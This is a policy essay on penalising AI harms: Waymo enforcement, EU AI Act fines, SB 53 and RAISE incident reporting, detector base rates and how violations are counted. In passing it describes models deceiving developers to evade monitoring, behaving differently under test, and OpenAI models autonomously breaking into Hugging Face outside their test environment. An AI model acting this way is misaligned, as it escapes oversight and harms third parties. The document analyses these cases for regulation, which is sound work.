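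But counting injury crashes may understate the danger of closed lanes, where a car at freeway speed could kill several workers. It also leaves out the restriction's main benefit, the pressure on Waymo to fix the software. A working fix would make every later freeway trip safer, so a few extra injuries during the pause could be worth it to prevent many more in the following years. This benefit disappears if Waymo would have fixed the problem just as quickly without the restriction, but the recurrence after the June update is some evidence that it would not have.

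The objection is more convincing when it is about unequal enforcement. When a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus. If regulators use Waymo's detailed logs to penalize its every mistake while most human drivers go unpunished, they will make driverless cars more expensive relative to human driving, which is more dangerous. Cameras on school buses avoid this problem because regulators can use them to fine whoever drives past.

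Enforcement could also help driverless cars spread by making people trust them. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 81% of Americans said they were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for stricter rules, and survey answers may not predict whether people would ride in the cars. But Cruise's service collapsed after one crash and a disputed video, which shows how much a company can lose when a regulator stops trusting it.

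The DMV could also make a restriction less disruptive by narrowing it. Its new powers let it limit when a company operates as well as which roads it uses. If most of the entries happened during overnight roadwork, for example, barring Waymo from freeways only at night would have prevented most of them while still allowing freeway rides during the day.

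## What can be detected and penalized in general-purpose AI

A driverless car that enters a closed lane breaks a rule at a known time and place. Few rules of that kind exist for general-purpose AI. Laws written for its developers mostly penalize procedural failures, such as failing to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

### What triggers a fine

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently:

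- broke the Act's rules for such models;
- withheld information the Commission had requested, or supplied false information;
- ignored a corrective measure; or
- refused access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate.

None of these requires an injury. The rules for general-purpose models mostly concern documentation and copyright. For the most capable models, they also cover risk assessment, incident reporting and security. The duty to reduce serious risks comes closest to regulating what a model does, but the Act does not list forbidden answers or actions for such a model. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, and it can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

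Article 99 covers other AI systems. Its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for banned practices, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. Many of those other duties also concern process. For example, the draft Act required developers of high-risk systems to identify the risks that remained after they had met its other requirements, and to reduce them to an acceptable level, according to *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022). The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

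The bans are closer to penalties for unsafe acts. On 2 December 2026, the EU began prohibiting AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Some bans also refer to harm. For example, the ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Harm also affects the size of an Article 99 fine. Authorities must consider how many people were affected and how much damage they suffered. They also consider what the company did to reduce the harm, according to the compliance site agentliability-eu. A company can therefore owe a fine when nobody is hurt, but it will probably owe more if somebody is. Weil's proposal is the reverse, with harm triggering the payment and the risk determining its size.

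American states have taken a narrower approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework," their plan for managing catastrophic risks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows the state to fine these developers if they fail to publish or submit a required document, make a false or misleading statement about their risks, don't report an incident, or break their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

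New York and Illinois have copied most of this. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though some Illinois duties start a year later. The table compares the penalties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | What can bring a fine | Maximum fine |
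|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models or obstructing the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| California SB 53 | Missing documents or reports, false statements, breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
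| Illinois SB 315 | The same, or skipping the yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a violation.

The state laws come closest to a safety rule when they penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. A developer that promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and then releases one untested, has broken the law even if the model is harmless. But a developer that promised only "appropriate" testing might legally release the same model untested. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer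 handles each risk.

The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, will check whether a developer complied with its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did with theirs.

### Incidents that mostly require an injury

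SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
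| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The last kind is the only near miss on the list. Developers don't have to report deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

Requiring an injury or death before a developer must report a critical safety incident makes the least sense for stolen weights. A thief can misuse the model from the first day, and may have made many copies before the theft leads to anyone being hurt or killed.

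A break-in by an AI model can also fall outside the definition. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. The dangers SB 53 covers include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But if nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the models had also deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

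The EU didn't learn of the break-in from a mandatory report either. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that it had found out from "a company blog post."

### How the state laws became narrower

Some of SB 53's incident categories did not originally require harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm," dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

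That cut matters most when a violation is profitable. Suppose hiding an incident saves a developer $2 million in lost sales. A $10 million fine would deter it if the chance of getting caught were above 20%. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the developer were certain to be caught. The $3 million fine that New York and Illinois can impose for a later violation would deter it only if the chance were above 67%.

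New York's law changed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 counted an incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm," according to the law firm Willkie (2025), and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The amended version, which became law on 27 March 2026 according to LegiPlex (2026), has no such ban and uses California's definition of an incident.

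A reasonable argument for the narrower definition is that an injury is easier to recognize than odd behavior by a model. The original bill, like SB 1047, left it unclear which odd behavior counted, so a developer might report thousands of trivial events to be safe, or report nothing and argue about the wording later. But this argument doesn't apply to stolen weights, because a developer that finds a copy of its model on someone else's server knows what has happened.

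Wharton's *SB 53* describes the California law as preventive rather than punitive, and offers two explanations. One is that catastrophic risks are too serious to leave to lawsuits after the fact. The other is that, after the veto of SB 1047, the bill's authors made concessions to industry so that it would survive. The amendments fit the second explanation better, since they removed near misses from the reporting duty, which a legislature that mainly wanted early warning would not have done.

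New York did improve on California in how it defines the start of the deadline. Its 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer in California might argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until its investigation is finished. Illinois uses New York's approach.

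### Enforcement so far

European enforcement has begun with requests for information. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

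In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI companies as the first test of the rules. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission can fine a company for a false answer even if it never proves that a model was unsafe.

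Besides companies' answers, the Commission can use complaints from the public and from businesses that build on a general-purpose model, as well as reports that people who work with AI developers submit through a confidential whistleblower tool. National enforcement is further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for their AI regulators, a step due in August 2025.

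In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry uses the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, not an AI law.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices even if no one has been hurt. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, and a misleading claim about safety can be deceptive even if the product never fails. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It normally obtains an order against the company first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. A developer could therefore expect a first violation to bring little more than legal costs and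 bad publicity.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well California's reporting duty works. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and doing so requires a lawsuit, which would normally be public. But the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state must publish its first yearly summary by January 2027, with the information anonymized and combined, so readers will be unable to compare developers.

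### Whether a regulator can count unsafe conversations

Legislators could go further and penalize unsafe acts by the model itself, such as explaining to a user how to make a nerve agent. Someone would then have to find those acts among an enormous number of harmless ones.

The detector in the earlier example of false accusations wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 100,000. Suppose a less accurate one scans a billion conversations, of which 1,000 are unsafe. It also catches 90% of the unsafe conversations, but it wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones. It flags about 1,000,900 conversations, of which only 900 are really unsafe. If *r* is the share of conversations that are unsafe, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *a* its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

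*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Here, about 0.09% of flags, or one in 1,100, are correct, so a regulator that fined the developer for every flag would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

The same detector would work well for catching drivers who illegally pass stopped school buses. If cars met a stopped bus 100,000 times and passed it illegally 1,000 times, the detector would flag 900 real violations and 99 false ones, so about 90% of its accusations would be correct. It does better here than with chatbots only because the violations are more common. For half of its chatbot flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million safe conversations.

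Checking the flags by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours. At $40 an hour, reviewers would cost $3.3 million, or about $3,700 for each real violation. The expense would be worthwhile if the violations were attempts to build weapons, but not if they were mostly rude jokes.

Checking a random sample of flags takes less work than checking all of them. In a sample of 100,000, reviewers would find about 90 real violations, which is enough to estimate the total among all the flags to within about 20%. The regulator could then base a fine on the estimated total without proving each violation separately.

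The sample would give no information about the 100 unsafe conversations that the detector missed. Those are scattered among almost a billion others, so a random sample of a million unflagged conversations would have only a 10% chance of including any of them. If developers used their own detectors, those with the worst detectors would tend to look safest, so a fair comparison requires the same detector for everyone. A regulator would also need access to a great many private conversations.

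Reviewers would also need a clear rule for which answers count as violations, because the same chemistry answer could help a student pass an exam or help someone make a poison. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form. This exclusion is sensible, but anyone applying it to a single answer would have to know whether a determined person could find similar information elsewhere.

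Test questions avoid the problem of rarity. Suppose a regulator asks a model 10,000 dangerous questions and the model gives forbidden answers to 500. The same detector would flag 450 of those and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 9,500 answers, so about 98% of the flags would be correct. The law could set a maximum failure rate for such a test and penalize developers that release models that exceed it. However, models can behave differently during tests, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is safe in ordinary use.

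### How many violations one fault makes

Even a perfect detector wouldn't determine how many fines a developer owes. Illinois had this problem with its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting people's fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation, or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that they don't have to show any further injury, so this is an act-based sanction that victims enforce themselves.

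The restaurant chain White Castle had employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held by four votes to three that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years would have 2,500 claims, worth $2.5 million at the lower rate.

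The court noted that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature clarify the law. In August 2024, the state changed it so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. At $1,000 per employee, the 9,500 employees could then recover at most $9.5 million, about 1/1,800 of the previous maximum for the same conduct.

AI developers could face an even wider range of penalties. Suppose a legislature applied SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation to forbidden answers, and a faulty release gave 1,000 such answers a day for 30 days, reaching 10,000 people in total.

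| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 30,000 | $30 billion |
| Each person who received one | 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Each day | 30 | $30 million |
| The faulty release | 1 | $1 million |

If each answer caused $500 of expected harm, the total would be $15 million. The maximum penalty would be 2,000 times that total if each answer counted as a violation, but only a fifteenth of it if each release did. A court could impose less than the maximum, but a developer deciding how much to spend on safety needs a better idea of what it might owe.

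Mills reports that US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer up to $7.5 million. Daily penalties give developers a reason to fix faults quickly, but courts would have to decide whether to count a faulty release as one violation or 30,000.

It would be better to treat the fault as one violation and base the fine on its effects. If sampling suggested that the release had given 30,000 forbidden answers, each causing $500 of expected harm, and the regulator had a 50% chance of discovering such a fault, the fine would be $30 million (*f* = *h*/*p*). The regulator could add a daily charge from the day the developer learned of the fault. An error in the estimate would change the fine proportionately, while a dispute over what counts as a "violation"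 could change it by a factor of thousands.

SB 53 has the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. It doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so if a developer released five models without a test it had promised, the maximum penalty might be $1 million or $5 million. The penalty for a report 200 days late might be no higher than for one a day late.

### What incident databases count

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the editors of a public collection of more than 750 AI incidents decide what counts as an incident and how many there were. The database includes "near harm," in which an AI system would have hurt someone if circumstances had been different, as when Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. A separate category, "issues," covers harms or near harms that haven't yet happened or that nobody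 has detected. The editors sometimes think of issues as incidents waiting to happen.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the term "hazard" for an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. Paeth and colleagues expect this to become the standard term. "Hazard" is much broader than "near harm". A car that runs a red light past a pedestrian is a near harm, while a car that a hacker could take over is a hazard even when parked in a garage.

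A broad definition of "hazard" is useful for a database, because a warning takes little effort and might prevent an accident. It would be a poor basis for fines, because almost any capable general-purpose model could plausibly lead to harm. Fining every hazard would amount to fining developers for releasing models. Near harm is a better basis, but an investigator has to judge what would have happened otherwise. That is fairly easy when a car runs a red light, but much harder when a chatbot explains part of a dangerous procedure to someone who may never have intended to use it.

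SB 53's definition of an incident is narrower than either of these. If a developer lost control of a model and it almost caused a fatal accident, the event would be a near harm in the database, but the developer wouldn't have to report it in California unless the model had also deceived them.

The database's editors also face the counting problem, because a popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people, and reports often contain too little technical detail to tell the cases apart. They have proposed grouping such cases as "variants" of one incident if they involve the same AI system, the same cause and similar harms. A regulator could use the same test to decide whether 30,000 forbidden answers came from one fault.

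Some harms are hard to divide into incidents. An algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against many Dutch families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. That could count as one incident or thousands, and it is unclear when it began or ended. If a law set a fixed fine per incident, the punishment would largely depend on which count the editors chose.

### Which violations suit a fine

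A violation is a good candidate for a fine if the rule is clear, someone can check whether a developer broke it, and breaking it makes harm more likely. Few violations in general-purpose AI meet all three conditions.

| Violation | Is the rule clear? | Can a regulator check? | Is it tied to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing no safety framework | Yes | Yes, by looking | Weakly |
| Hiding an incident | Only if "incident" is well defined | Rarely, without a whistleblower | Strongly, if the incident is serious |
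| Breaking one's own framework | Depends on the wording | Yes, with an audit | Depends on the promise |
| Leaving AI-generated images unmarked | Yes | Yes, by testing | Weakly |
| Generating sexual images of real people without consent | Mostly | Yes, by testing | Strongly |
| Giving a dangerous answer | Often not | Not one conversation at a time | Varies |
| Breaking into someone else's computers | Yes | Often, from the victim's records | Strongly |
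| Losing control of model weights to a thief | Yes | Rarely, from outside | Strongly |

Labeling rules are clear but prevent little injury. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to make their chatbots tell users that they are AI, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognize it. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A regulator could generate 1,000 images and count how many lack the mark. Perfect compliance would help people recognize fakes, but it wouldn't make a model any less able to help with a cyberattack.

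Specific promises about testing are more useful than vague ones. An auditor can easily check "We will complete these five tests before release" because the tests and the release both have dates. A developer that skips the tests releases a model without knowing whether it is dangerous, even though skipping them doesn't itself make the model dangerous. A legislature could set a minimum list of tests so that developers couldn't avoid fines by promising nothing.

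Computer break-ins by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers) are the unsafe acts best suited to a penalty. Breaking into a computer is already a crime when a person does it, so legislators wouldn't have to invent a new standard. The victim also has a reason to look for evidence. Unlike harm from a chatbot, the harm doesn't depend on what a user later does with an answer.

Such a rule would need limits. Companies hire people to attack their own systems and find weaknesses, and an agent that does this with permission has done nothing wrong. If a user deliberately turns an agent against someone else, the user should usually bear most of the blame, and the developer's share should depend on whether it had reasonable safeguards. The case for fining the developer is strongest when the agent broke in on its own initiative. The fine should be lower if the developer reports the break-in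 promptly, because a skilled agent may leave few traces and the developer's logs may be the only complete record.

When model weights are stolen, the developer should be penalized more for failing to report the theft than for the theft itself. The developer is also a victim, and a large fine for the theft would give it a reason to hide it. California could require developers to report any confirmed theft within days, even if no one was hurt, by removing a few words from its definition of a reportable incident. The extra reports would be a burden only if thefts of frontier models were far more common than the public knows, and in that case the state would need them even more.
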